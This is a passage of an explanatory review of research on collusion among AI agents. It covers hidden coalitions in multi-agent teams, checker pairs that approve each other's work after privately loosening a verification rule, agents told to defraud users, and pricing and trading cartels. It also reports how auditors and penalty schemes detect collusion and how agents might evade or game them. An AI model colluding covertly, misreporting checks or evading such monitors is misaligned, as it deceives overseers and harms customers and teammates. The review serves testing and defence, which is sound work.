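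The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to talk, and agents that exchange more messages may plan better even if others can read them. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra communication. A tester could separate the two by adding a third condition, in which the pair gets the same number of extra messages on a channel everyone can read. The judge may need a similar check, because one of its three scoring guides lists secrecy as a sign of strong collusion.

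### When words and actions disagree

Nakamura and colleagues distinguish three kinds of collusion. In direct collusion, the agents' messages show a plan and the coalition gains from its actions. In hidden collusion, the coalition gains but the messages look innocent. In attempted collusion, the agents plan together but gain nothing.

The paper's main results describe collusion among ordinary agents as mostly hidden, but its appendix describes it as mostly attempted. The first description is based on the counts in the table above, where any increase in advantage counted as a gain but the judge's score had to rise by a full point. The averages support the second description.

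An attempt at collusion may fail because the agents coordinate badly. When Nakamura and colleagues let colluding agents built on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, choose before everyone else, the colluders did little better because they did not take the good choices available. In another test with the same model, plainly telling the agents to maximise the pair's reward gave them a larger advantage than urging them to deceive and manipulate. A tester who tried only the most aggressive instructions could therefore underestimate what a coalition can do.

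Models whose messages became more suspicious did not tend to gain more. The correlations were −0.24 without instructions to collude and −0.14 with them, and neither was statistically significant. A tester who relied only on the judge would therefore have a poor idea of which models did damage.

### Control, persuasion and numbers

The remaining Colosseum experiments instructed agents to collude and varied what the coalition could do. Most used only five versions of each problem, so small differences in the results are weak evidence.

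Coalitions were better at favouring themselves when they controlled a scarce resource. In the hospital environment, department agents schedule patients, and an agent called the provisioner distributes supplies among them. Coalitions that included the provisioner kept their own regret at 0.02 to 0.08 when they tried to favour themselves, and usually ended up with an advantage. Overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, the same as in a normal run, so an operator who watched only the team's score would have noticed nothing. Coalitions of departments alone were less successful, with regret of 0.20 to 0.32 when they tried to favour themselves without lowering the team's score.

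Some coalitions had instructions to damage the team even at their own expense. Those that included the provisioner raised overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.30. Coalitions of departments alone raised it to between 0.13 and 0.20 with OpenAI's models, but only to 0.07 with Kimi K2.

The evidence on persuasion is less consistent. In the ticket environment, colluders tried three persuasion tactics on the other agents: presenting a poor choice as helpful, claiming authority, and offering a favour in return. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that persuasion generally helped the coalition. They tested three models in three network shapes, giving nine comparisons for each tactic.

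| Tactic | Mean coalition regret | Comparisons in which it lowered coalition regret |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | 5.09 | – |
| Helpful misdirection | 4.58 | 5 of 9 |
| Claimed authority | 4.84 | 5 of 9 |
| Exchange of favours | 5.71 | 3 of 9 |

Persuasion lowered coalition regret in 13 of 27 comparisons, which is about what chance would produce. But helpful misdirection lowered it for all three models when messages passed through one central agent. In the worst cases, claiming authority or trading favours more than doubled the coalition's regret, because both colluders went after the same ticket and incurred the penalty for duplicates.

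A third set of tests used the meeting environment, where adversaries repeatedly told the team that a certain agent was away all week. In most network shapes, belief in the false claim grew roughly in proportion to the number of adversaries, but the team's score was less sensitive to that number. When each adversary lied about a different agent, the score fell further even though fewer agents believed the lies. The number of agents who accept a false claim is therefore a poor measure of the harm.

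Network shape mattered mainly when the adversaries spread different lies. Belief in the lies often stayed low when every agent could talk to every other, or when one central agent connected them all. In both networks, no agent was more than two steps from another, so uncompromised agents could check a claim with their neighbours.

### An auditor and a shared record

Nakamura and colleagues tested two safeguards. In the first, a language model acting as an auditor read the private channel and reported any coalition planning it found there on the public channel. They ran teams of GPT-5.4-mini agents on 40 versions of the ticket problem and instructed the pair to favour itself. The auditor reduced coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42, a drop of 3.38 (interval 0.71 to 6.06).

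The auditor was told to flag any private agreement about which tasks to claim or leave, whether or not the agents discussed its effect on others. This makes coalitions easy to catch, but the auditor would also flag two honest colleagues who privately agreed to split their work. Every team in this test contained a coalition, so the test can't measure the false-alarm rate. The auditor also had access to the channel the agents used, and an operator may not have that access if agents find a channel that nobody provided.

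The second safeguard, which the studies of persuasive insiders did not test, was to check claims against a shared record. Every agent could see an unalterable record of when the victim of the lie was available. The share of agents that accepted the false claim fell from 20 per cent (8 of 40) to zero, even though the adversaries kept repeating it. This is close to the easiest possible case, since the record was correct, directly contradicted the claim and was already visible to every agent.

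### Two agents that check each other's work

Colosseum's agents make one set of decisions, so its tests leave out collusion that develops as agents learn from experience. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction*, studied pairs of agents that worked together for ten episodes and remembered earlier episodes. In every episode, each agent did its own task, such as looking for a bug in code, and then judged whether the other's answer was right.

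The rule allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete log of how the partner had done it. These logs were typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but the messages could carry only about 1,000, so the agents had to reject everything to follow the rule. Yet they earned points when their verdicts matched the true quality of the work, and most of the work was correct.

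Shi and colleagues counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that both agents accepted at least once in 93.6 per cent of the original runs, across ten models. It also reports how often this happened on ten of the 50 task sequences. The table covers six of the ten models.

| Model | Episodes in which both accepted | Tasks solved correctly |
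|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 88.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 86.0% |

The scoring explains much of this. An agent earned 10 points for a correct verdict on its partner's work and another 10 if the partner's verdict on the agent's work was correct. When Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3.6-27B, the agents solved 87 per cent of their tasks. At that rate, an agent that accepts without looking earns 8.7 points per verdict on average, and one that follows the rule earns 1.3. The agents had instructions to maximise their reward while complying with the rule, so accepting was a breach even though it earned more points.

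None of these Qwen agents accepted without the log in the first episode, but all of them had done so by the sixth. After each episode, the agents learned whether their verdict had been right and wrote a private note to use later. In the original runs, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note that loosened the rule before they first broke it. After such a note, agents that were still rejecting accepted next time in 63.8 per cent of cases, compared with 11.4 per cent after other notes. The feedback could have led to both the notes and the breaches, so this difference does not prove that the notes caused the breaches.

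Luo and colleagues argue that the pressure grows as agents become more competent, because an agent that follows the rules is told more often that it was wrong. Across the six models in the table and the other four, the correlation between tasks solved and collusive episodes is 0.46. This is in the predicted direction, but with only ten models it could easily be chance. Gemma 4 solved about as many tasks as the average model but colluded far less than any other.

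A penalty for approving bad work would not easily fix the problem. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Luo and colleagues calculate that, when partners are right 87 per cent of the time, the extra penalty for accepting incorrect work would have to exceed about 11 points before rejecting earned more points on average. If partners became more accurate, the penalty would have to rise.

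### Whether the checkers really colluded

An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept, even if they decided separately. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, ran a shorter version of the experiment with code tasks and three models, and examined how collusion had started in 45 pairs. Nine pairs had explicitly agreed to collude in their messages. The other 36 colluded only tacitly, and in each of them at least one agent had privately relaxed the rule.

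The rule was also a bad one. Cahyono describes accepting a summary as a reasonable adaptation to a rule that the agents could not satisfy, and an operator learns nothing from a checker that rejects everything. But the agents' acceptances were not much more informative. In Luo and colleagues' runs, 13 per cent of the work was incorrect and 10.5 per cent of all verdicts accepted incorrect work, so the pairs approved about four-fifths of the faulty answers they were supposed to catch.

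An operator can change the conditions that produced this behavior. Cahyono ran 45 pairs without any reward or feedback on their verdicts, and none of them colluded in 450 episodes. Because Cahyono removed both at once, the result doesn't show which one mattered.

Shi and colleagues found that limiting the agents' history also reduced collusion. After collusion had formed, Cahyono erased both agents' memories and stopped the reward, and joint acceptance fell to zero. When the reward continued after the erasure, the pairs colluded again in 12 to 79 per cent of the next five episodes, depending on the model. If the memories remained, collusion could also continue after the reward stopped, which makes any repair harder.

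Cahyono then planted faults in one agent's work and made it possible to send complete logs. Agents that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135 faulty answers. But agents don't always send the complete log when they can. In Luo and colleagues' runs with longer messages, untrained agents sent it only half the time, and 47.5 per cent of verdicts were acceptances without one. The figure was still 35 per cent under a looser check that ignored differences in formatting. A safer system would deliver the log automatically and block any approval until it had arrived.

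Pairing two different models did little to prevent collusion. With fresh memories and the usual reward, 38 of Cahyono's 90 mixed pairs (42%) colluded at least twice within five episodes, compared with 21 of 45 pairs (47%) that shared a model. Collusion depended more on which models were used than on whether the two agents shared one. All 15 pairs of DeepSeek agents colluded, but only 2 of 15 pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents did.

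Luo and colleagues tried to remove the behavior through training. An agent gained a point for a correct verdict based on the complete log and lost one for a wrong verdict. If it judged without the log, it lost a point for accepting but not for rejecting. They also rewarded the agents for solving their own tasks. After 192 practice runs of six episodes each, collusive episodes fell from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent on new task sequences, with no detectable loss in the agents' own work. In a comparison run without the reward for solving tasks, the agents became worse at those tasks.

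The training also remained effective when a trained agent worked with an untrained one. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5 per cent of its verdicts, compared with 69.0 per cent for its partner. One trained member can therefore prevent most such joint approvals, but it doesn't correct its partner's behavior. The method also needs a rule whose evidence a program can check, and Luo and colleagues tested it only in this environment.

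### Groups with instructions to commit fraud

In the Colosseum experiment, the pair instructed to favour itself also had a private channel, so the comparison with a normal team cannot show how much the channel contributed. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the channel's effect. On a simulated social platform, ten malicious agents, all instructed to commit fraud, tried to persuade 100 simulated users to send them money. The experimenters varied only whether the malicious agents could privately share information and plan together.

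| Malicious agents (DeepSeek-R1) | Users defrauded | Private conversations that ended in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Without private coordination | 17% | 35.0% |
| With private coordination | 41% | 60.2% |

The 24-point difference is probably not just variation between runs. In several experiments with the same number of agents and another model, DeepSeek-V3, the share of users defrauded varied by only 7 points, from 11 to 18 per cent. Private coordination seems to let agents do much more harm when they already share a harmful goal. This is compatible with Nakamura and colleagues' finding that ordinary agents gained no reliable advantage from a private channel.

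The result depended heavily on the models, which are all older ones. With coordination allowed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet agents defrauded 17 per cent of users and GPT-4o agents 4 per cent. The model playing the users also mattered. DeepSeek-V3 agents defrauded 11 per cent of users when Qwen2.5-32B played them, but only 1 per cent when DeepSeek-V3 did.

Ren and colleagues also counted how often the malicious agents acted together. At least two DeepSeek-R1 agents contacted the same user in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. The DeepSeek-R1 agents were also more successful at fraud, but the two models differ in many other ways, and DeepSeek-R1 may have done better because it was more persuasive or more active.

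Increasing the number of honest users from 100 to 500, with the same ten malicious agents, reduced the share of users defrauded from 12.0 to 1.4 per cent. There were 12 victims among 100 users, 15 among 200 and 7 among 500, so part of the fall in the percentage comes from dividing similar numbers of victims by more users. When the number of malicious agents grew in proportion, to 100 among 1,000 users, they eventually defrauded about as large a share as the ten had among 100.

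Warning labels reduced the share of users defrauded by DeepSeek-V3 agents from 15 to 10 per cent, but the share of private conversations that ended in fraud rose slightly. Removing suspicious accounts cut the share of users defrauded to 3 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent when all the honest users were told to warn one another.

This experiment resembles a working team less than the others do, because the users never shared a goal with the fraudsters. Its figures are therefore weak evidence of how often agents in a company's planning team would start to collude, or of what they would gain.

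### The evidence for each condition

In the table below, a condition is "tested by intervention" if researchers changed it and measured the result, "only correlated" if it varied along with collusion, and "conjectured" if the experiments discussed here do not test it.

| Condition | Status | Result or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to favour the coalition, plus a private channel | Tested by intervention | Advantage rose in 15 of 19 models |
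| Private channel without a hidden goal | Tested by intervention | Messages changed, but there was no reliable gain |
| Private coordination among agents told to commit fraud | Tested by intervention | Users defrauded rose from 17% to 41% |
| Reward and feedback that favour acceptance | Tested by intervention | No collusion without them, but their effects are not separated |
| A rule that agents cannot satisfy | Tested by intervention | Colluding agents rejected nearly all faulty work once full logs could be sent |
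| Memory of earlier episodes | Tested by intervention | Collusion fell with less memory, but returned if the reward continued |
| Control of a scarce resource | Tested by intervention | Coalitions gained without lowering the team's score |
| Persuasion tactics | Tested by intervention | Results were inconsistent |
| More colluders spreading one lie | Tested by intervention | Belief rose steadily, while the team's score was less sensitive |
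| Network shape | Tested by intervention | Short paths helped agents reject scattered lies |
| Private notes that loosen the rule | Only correlated | They usually came before the first breach |
| More competent partners | Only correlated | Weak relationship across ten models |
| Several agents contacting the same victim | Only correlated | Comparison of just two models |
| Secrecy itself, apart from extra communication | Conjectured | Needs an equally large public channel as a control |
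| Mutual checking among hundreds of agents | Conjectured | The checking experiments used pairs |

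## Testing whether trading and pricing agents coordinate against the market

Agents that trade or set prices for separate owners have no team score, and their collusion harms customers or other traders. Coalition advantage is therefore of little use here, and a tester has to compare the agents' prices and profits with what competition would have produced. Owners can't detect collusion by looking for losses, as they sometimes can with an attack on a trading agent, because successful collusion increases their profits.

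### When a cartel can last

A cartel is a group of sellers that together keep their prices above the competitive level. Each member could earn more for a while by charging slightly less than the others and taking their customers. The cartel lasts only if the members expect undercutting to lose them more later than it earns them now.

Suppose two sellers each earn 60 per period while both keep their prices high. A seller that undercuts the other earns 90 for one period. The rival then cuts its price too, and from then on each earns the competitive profit of 40. Whether undercutting is more profitable overall depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit next period.

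Keep the price high: 60 + 60δ + 60δ² + … = 60 / (1 − δ)

Undercut: 90 + 40δ + 40δ² + … = 90 + 40δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperation pays if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 60 ≥ 90(1 − δ) + 40δ, so δ must be at least 30/50, or 0.6. The general condition is

δ ≥ (deviation profit − cartel profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

With a discount factor of 0.7, cooperating is worth 200 and undercutting about 183. With a factor of 0.5, cooperating is worth 120 and undercutting 130, so the cartel collapses.

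More sellers make a cartel harder to sustain. Suppose n sellers offer identical products and share a profit of 100 equally. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes almost all of it, but competition then drives everyone's profit to zero. The threshold for sustaining the cartel becomes 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten.

Hidden prices also raise the threshold, because a seller can undercut for longer before the others notice. In the original example, if the others take two periods to react, the seller earns 90 twice before its profit falls to 40. The condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.6, so δ must be at least 0.77. With a delay of five periods, δ must be at least 0.90.

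δ is higher when sellers compete more often, because each period is shorter. If a seller values next year's profit at 95 per cent of this year's, δ is 0.95 for firms that set prices once a year. For firms that compete for one contract every ten years, δ is just under 0.60, so the cartel in the example would fail. For software that changes prices daily, δ is 0.9999, so impatience is unlikely to prevent collusion.

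The condition shows when a cartel can last, but not whether agents will form one. It also assumes that the agents don't know when the market will end. If they know which round is last, they know that undercutting in that round can't be punished, and cooperation may unravel backwards from there. A tester should therefore hide the number of rounds from the agents.

### Forcing one agent to undercut

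A test for a cartel needs a market whose competitive and monopoly prices the tester can calculate. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use a market with two sellers, A and B, whose products are similar but not identical. In its simplest version, each unit costs 1 to make, and A's sales at prices p_A and p_B are

100 × e^((2 − p_A)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p_A)/0.25) + e^((2 − p_B)/0.25) + 1]

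The competitive price is the one at which neither seller could earn more by changing only its own price. Here it is 1.47, and each seller earns 22.3 per period. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93 and earn 33.7 from each. A seller that deviates from the monopoly price for one period can earn at most 41.2, so the threshold for a lasting cartel, by the formula above, is only 0.39.

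The test itself has four steps:

1. Run each agent alone in a market, to check that it can find a profitable price without a competitor.
2. Put the agents together, let prices settle, and compare prices and profits with the two benchmarks.
3. Save the state of the market, force one agent to cut its price for one period, and then let it choose freely again.
4. Rerun the market from the same saved state without the forced cut, and compare.

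The tester should repeat the last two steps many times. In the example below, the prices are invented and the profits come from the formula.

| Period | A's price | B's price | A's profit | A's profit without the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 1.80 | 1.80 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| 1 (forced cut) | 1.60 | 1.80 | 36.3 | 32.7 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 22.3 | 32.7 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 27.2 | 32.7 |
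| 4 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 32.7 | 32.7 |

Before the test, the sellers' profits were about 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Seller A's price cut earned it an extra 3.7 in the first period and cost it 18 over the next three. If A expects this response to a price cut, it has a good reason to keep its price high.

B's price cut alone would be weak evidence of a cartel, because a seller that was simply competing would also respond to a price of 1.60 by lowering its own, to about 1.53. The return to 1.80 is stronger evidence, because a competing seller facing a rival at 1.80 would earn the most by charging about 1.61. In this example, both sellers pass up that extra profit before and after the test.

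If B had ignored the cut, A would have kept the extra 3.7, and the high price would need another explanation. The agents may have learned poorly, for example by trying low prices a few times under unlucky conditions and never trying them again. The tester can check this by replacing A with a program that searches for the most profitable response to B. If the program earns more by repeatedly undercutting B, the threat of punishment did not hold prices up.

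Customers pay too much whether the agents collude or have learned poorly, but the remedies differ. Better training might fix poor learning, but it could make a cartel more effective. High prices that depend on poor learning may also disappear when one owner installs a better agent.

### From Q-learning to language models

Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that pricing agents could learn to charge more than the competitive price without being told to collude. Their agents used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation and updates it by trial and error. Fish and colleagues describe the agents' strategies as resembling punishment that fades over several periods. They also note two objections to the result's practical importance, which are that such agents need long and costly training and that competitors could easily exploit them.

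Language models come already trained, so Fish and colleagues tested whether they would do the same. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods with instructions to maximise long-run profit. They saw each other's past prices but couldn't exchange messages. One version of the instructions told them to avoid anything that would undermine profit, and another reminded them that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times.

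Over the last 50 periods, prices were above the competitive level with both sets of instructions. Without the reminder about lower prices, they were much higher, and total profits were close to the monopoly level. Yet when asked whether a lower price would sell more, those agents consistently said yes. The reminder seems to have directed the agents' attention more than it gave them new information. The 2026 version of the paper reports that the main findings also hold with GPT-5.2.

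Fish and colleagues looked for punishment in the agents' plans and in the pattern of their prices. They reset finished runs to an earlier point, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran the next period again. The agent then charged substantially more, which shows that such a plan can raise prices. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war, so the experiment doesn't show how much this concern contributed to high prices in ordinary runs.

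The agents also tended to lower or raise their prices after a competitor did the same. This is consistent with punishment and reward, but the example above shows that ordinary competitors follow each other's prices too. A forced price cut followed by a return to the old price would more clearly distinguish punishment and reward from ordinary competition.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker result. With the instructions that had produced near-monopoly profits, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. With the reminder about lower prices, the average price fell below the competitive level, and only 29 per cent of runs exceeded that level. Garra reproduced the effect of the wording, but not the finding that both sets of instructions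 lead to high prices.

An older model, DeepSeek-V3, was excluded from the main experiment because it failed the test of setting prices on its own. Since the wording of the instructions alone moved prices this much, an agent needs a new test whenever its instructions or its model changes.

### Sellers with and without a channel

Communication might help agents agree on a price without learning it from the market. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents, which all paid the same wholesale price of 10 and were each instructed to maximise their own profit. With a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One agent argued in round 1 that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

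This is direct evidence of an agreement, and the larger number of sellers did not prevent it. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because sellers with identical costs would also match prices under fierce competition, at just above 10. The account doesn't include the agents' prices, their profits or the number of runs, and it doesn't report a forced price cut.

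The agents may also have matched prices because they reasoned alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents played a repeated game in which each could cooperate or betray the others. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Similar reasoning can destroy cooperation as well as produce it. Repeating the pricing game with different models would show how much the matching depends on this similarity.

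*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tests a market in which buyers can resist high prices. Five sellers valued each lot of metal at $80, and five buyers valued it at $100, so the competitive price was $90. In each of 30 rounds, the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. The sellers could message each other in all but one of the conditions below.

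| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, an overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that sellers collude more when they can communicate. The asking prices of sellers who could communicate stayed above $90 and became more alike, while sellers who couldn't communicate stopped asking for more than $90 after the first ten rounds. But when sellers could communicate, the average trade price was barely above $90, and its uncertainty range ($88.06 to $92.87) includes the competitive price.

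The sellers also seem to have earned less with messages, though the uncertainty is large. Dividing total profit by the average margin gives an estimate of about 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. The sellers coordinated on prices that many buyers refused to pay. A tester who looked only at asking prices would have overstated the sellers' success and the harm to the buyers who did trade, and would have missed the trades that never took place.

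Pressure from the chief executive had the clearest effect on price. In a message, the chief executive warned sellers that the company would shut them down unless their margins were healthy, and said that management was tracking the average price of their completed trades. The sellers raised that average but earned no more overall, so they may have been following a badly chosen target as much as responding to pressure.

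The overseer, which read the sellers' messages and could restrict them, lowered prices when there was no pressure but made almost no difference when there was. An operator testing a monitor should therefore give the agents the incentives they will have in deployment.

### Two ways for traders to collude

Traders can collude by trading less. If several of them know that an asset is worth more than its price, they compete to buy it, and their orders push the price up. If each of them buys less, the price stays low and they make more profit together.

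*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates such a market with Q-learning agents as speculators. In each period, the speculators know the true value of a short-lived asset and decide how much to trade. Other participants trade at random or ignore news about the asset's value. A market maker sees the total order flow and sets the price. The speculators cannot communicate, and they learn from profits, past prices and asset values.

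In some markets, the trading agents learned to use prices as a signal. If the price had moved only moderately with the asset's value in the previous period, they all traded cautiously. If it had moved strongly, which suggested that someone had traded aggressively, they all traded aggressively for a while before returning to caution. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence", and it resembles a cartel that punishes members who break ranks.

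In other markets, the speculators became cautious because of a flaw in how they learned. Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's value like this:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (latest profit + discounted value of the next situation)

Here α is the weight on new experience. As an example, ignore the value of the next situation, set α to 0.5, and suppose cautious trading always earns 5. Aggressive trading earns 20 or loses 8 with equal probability, for an average of 6. If the agent starts with the correct estimate of 6 for aggressive trading and then loses 8, the estimate falls to −1. The agent switches to cautious trading and never corrects the estimate unless it randomly tries aggressive trading again.

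Good luck has the opposite effect only briefly. After a profit of 20, the estimate rises to 13, so the agent keeps trading aggressively. The next loss lowers the estimate to 2.5, and the agent switches to caution again. The agent therefore keeps testing the better action after good luck but abandons it after bad luck. When all the speculators make this mistake, they stop competing hard and earn more together. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

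The two mechanisms need different market conditions.

| Market condition | Collusion through punishment | Collusion through biased learning |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Little random trading and many investors who ignore news | Much random trading or few investors who ignore news |
| Fewer speculators | More collusion | More collusion |
| Less random trading | More collusion | Less collusion |
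| More weight on future profits | More collusion | Little effect |

Speculators can punish a competitor for deviating only if prices reveal the deviation. When random trading is heavy, they cannot tell whether a competitor or a random order moved the price. The same problem arises when too few investors ignore news, because speculators then have to trade cautiously anyway to avoid revealing what they know, and the price carries too little information to expose a deviation.

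*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) adds that profits were above the competitive level when random trading was low or high, but not when it was moderate. A tester who tried only moderate levels of random trading could therefore miss both mechanisms.

Both mechanisms, punishment and biased learning, made the simulated market less liquid and its prices less accurate. It is less clear whether both count as collusion. In the opinion article *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to using the word when there is no agreement or intent. That objection is weaker for punishment, because each speculator's trades depend on what the others appear to have done. With biased learning, the speculators separately make similar mistakes, which is hard to call coordination. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that biased learning may not count as collusion by Calvano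 and colleagues' standard.

Forcing one speculator to trade aggressively should show whether punishment or biased learning sustains the collusion. The other speculators should retaliate if punishment sustains it. If biased learning is responsible, they should not retaliate in this way, and the deviating speculator may discover that aggressive trading is profitable.

These results may not carry over to language models. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learning agents with language models in a different problem, where investors decide whether to withdraw money from a fund. The Q-learning investors coordinated well, but the language-model investors' more varied beliefs weakened their coordination.

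### Speculators that plan ahead

The agents in that simulation reacted to past results. Newer work by the same researchers gives speculators a planning module so they can anticipate how a trade today will change the market later. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market that also includes trend-following investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

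After good news, the planning speculators buy together and push the price above the asset's value. Trend followers then buy as well, and the speculators sell to them before the price falls back. The same strategy works in reverse after bad news. According to Goldstein, the speculators learn this strategy without communicating.

This kind of coordination is harder to sustain than an ordinary cartel. Once the price is far above the asset's value, each speculator would profit from selling before the others. If one deviates early and the bubble never forms, the others have little profit left to withhold as punishment. In the simulations, the speculators overcame both problems with rules that responded to earlier price movements, and destabilised the market when trend following was strong.

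A test that checks only for persistently high profits or cautious trading could miss this pattern, because the speculators trade aggressively. The tester should also compare the price with the asset's true value over time and rerun the market with fewer trend followers. If the bubbles shrink, the speculators were probably exploiting the trend followers.

Goldstein argues that the simulations are credible evidence about real markets because the algorithms have no information about whether they are in a laboratory. This avoids a common objection to experiments with people, who may behave differently when someone is watching. But an algorithm learns from the other traders and the market's rules, so it may learn different strategies in a real market than in a simulated one.

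### A written ban compared with penalties

An operator or market authority could tell agents not to collude, or punish them when they appear to be colluding. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in a market where two sellers choose how much of each of two products to make. They based the market on *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), which found that language-model sellers divided such a market by each concentrating on one product.

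Dividing a market isn't always harmful. In the 2024 experiment, each seller could make one product at a cost of 40 and the other at 50, so some specialisation was efficient. Agents often produced about 80 units of their cheaper product and 5 of the other. The table gives the results for one product, calculated from the reported demand formula (price = 100 − total output / 2).

| | Competitive outcome | Split reported in 2024 | Full monopoly |
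|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the low-cost seller | 47 | 80 | 60 |
| Output of the high-cost seller | 27 | 5 | 0 |
| Price | 63.3 | 57.5 | 70 |
| Combined profit | 1,444 | 1,438 | 1,800 |

The agents divided the market but produced so much that customers paid less than they would have under competition, and the sellers earned no extra profit. A tester who measured only specialisation would have concluded that the agents were colluding severely.

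Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), based on how specialised the sellers were and how far one of them dominated each product. In one condition, the agents had no rule against collusion. In another, their instructions banned it. In the third, a monitoring program issued warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. It also sent the sellers their status every round and explained how to return to good standing. Each condition had 90 runs.

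| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ban made little difference on average, but its effect varied by model. Under the ban, the score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast agents but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini agents. Penalties lowered the score in all six combinations of models. The program issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it took some action in 81 of the 90 runs.

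Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference with a simple condition. Collusion stops paying if

probability of a penalty × expected loss from it ≥ extra profit from colluding

In the earlier cartel example, colluding earns an extra 20 per period. If a monitor catches and punishes it a quarter of the time, the penalty must be at least 80 to cancel that gain. An unenforced ban carries no expected penalty, so it works only if the agents follow it for other reasons.

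The experiment is good evidence that penalties changed what the agents produced, but weaker evidence that customers benefited. The monitoring program and the collusion score both tracked specialisation and dominance, so agents could improve their score by avoiding those patterns without competing harder. The fall in profit doesn't prove that customers benefited either, because the fines themselves reduced profits. The researchers acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. Reporting prices alongside the score would help detect this.

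The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the fines. Agents facing penalties received feedback every round, while agents under the ban saw one fixed text, and the researchers had tuned the penalties in pilot runs. Giving another group the same status notices without fines would show how much the information alone achieved.

Garra tested similar measures in the pricing market and found that a written warning lowered prices but left some of them above the competitive level. Charging agents for the expected damages from high prices brought prices close to that level, even when agents had the instructions that had produced the highest prices. Adding an active extra participant to the market had the largest effect. Both studies therefore support changing the agents' incentives over relying on instructions, although their results differ on whether a written rule helps at all.

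### What real markets add

In the best-known field study of pricing software, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) examined German petrol stations. They had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. After adoption, profit margins rose at stations with local competitors but not at stations without them. Where two stations competed, margins rose only when both had adopted the software.

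This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped each station understand its customers better, because a station without competitors should have benefited as well. It is consistent with software that learned not to compete. But the researchers could not inspect the software or force a station to undercut its rivals, so they could not test directly whether the software punished undercutting. The study also provides no evidence about language models, which were not setting prices at those stations.

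Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and co-authors, which found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. This evidence is broader but less specific. Firms that adopt such tools may differ from others in many ways, and a firm can also raise its markup by predicting demand better, without coordinating.

Companies have begun to use language models in pricing. According to Fish and colleagues, generative AI pricing tools have been adopted by several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, and by Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. Their adoption doesn't show that the tools collude. In financial markets, Dou and colleagues cite a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. But Goldstein says that no data are available on which traders use which algorithms.

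There seems to be no public evidence that deployed language-model traders have colluded, but this is weak reassurance because outsiders cannot see which agents are trading or what instructions they have. The owner of a pricing agent can see more, and can test a copy of the agent against other copies and other models, force price cuts, and keep the results.

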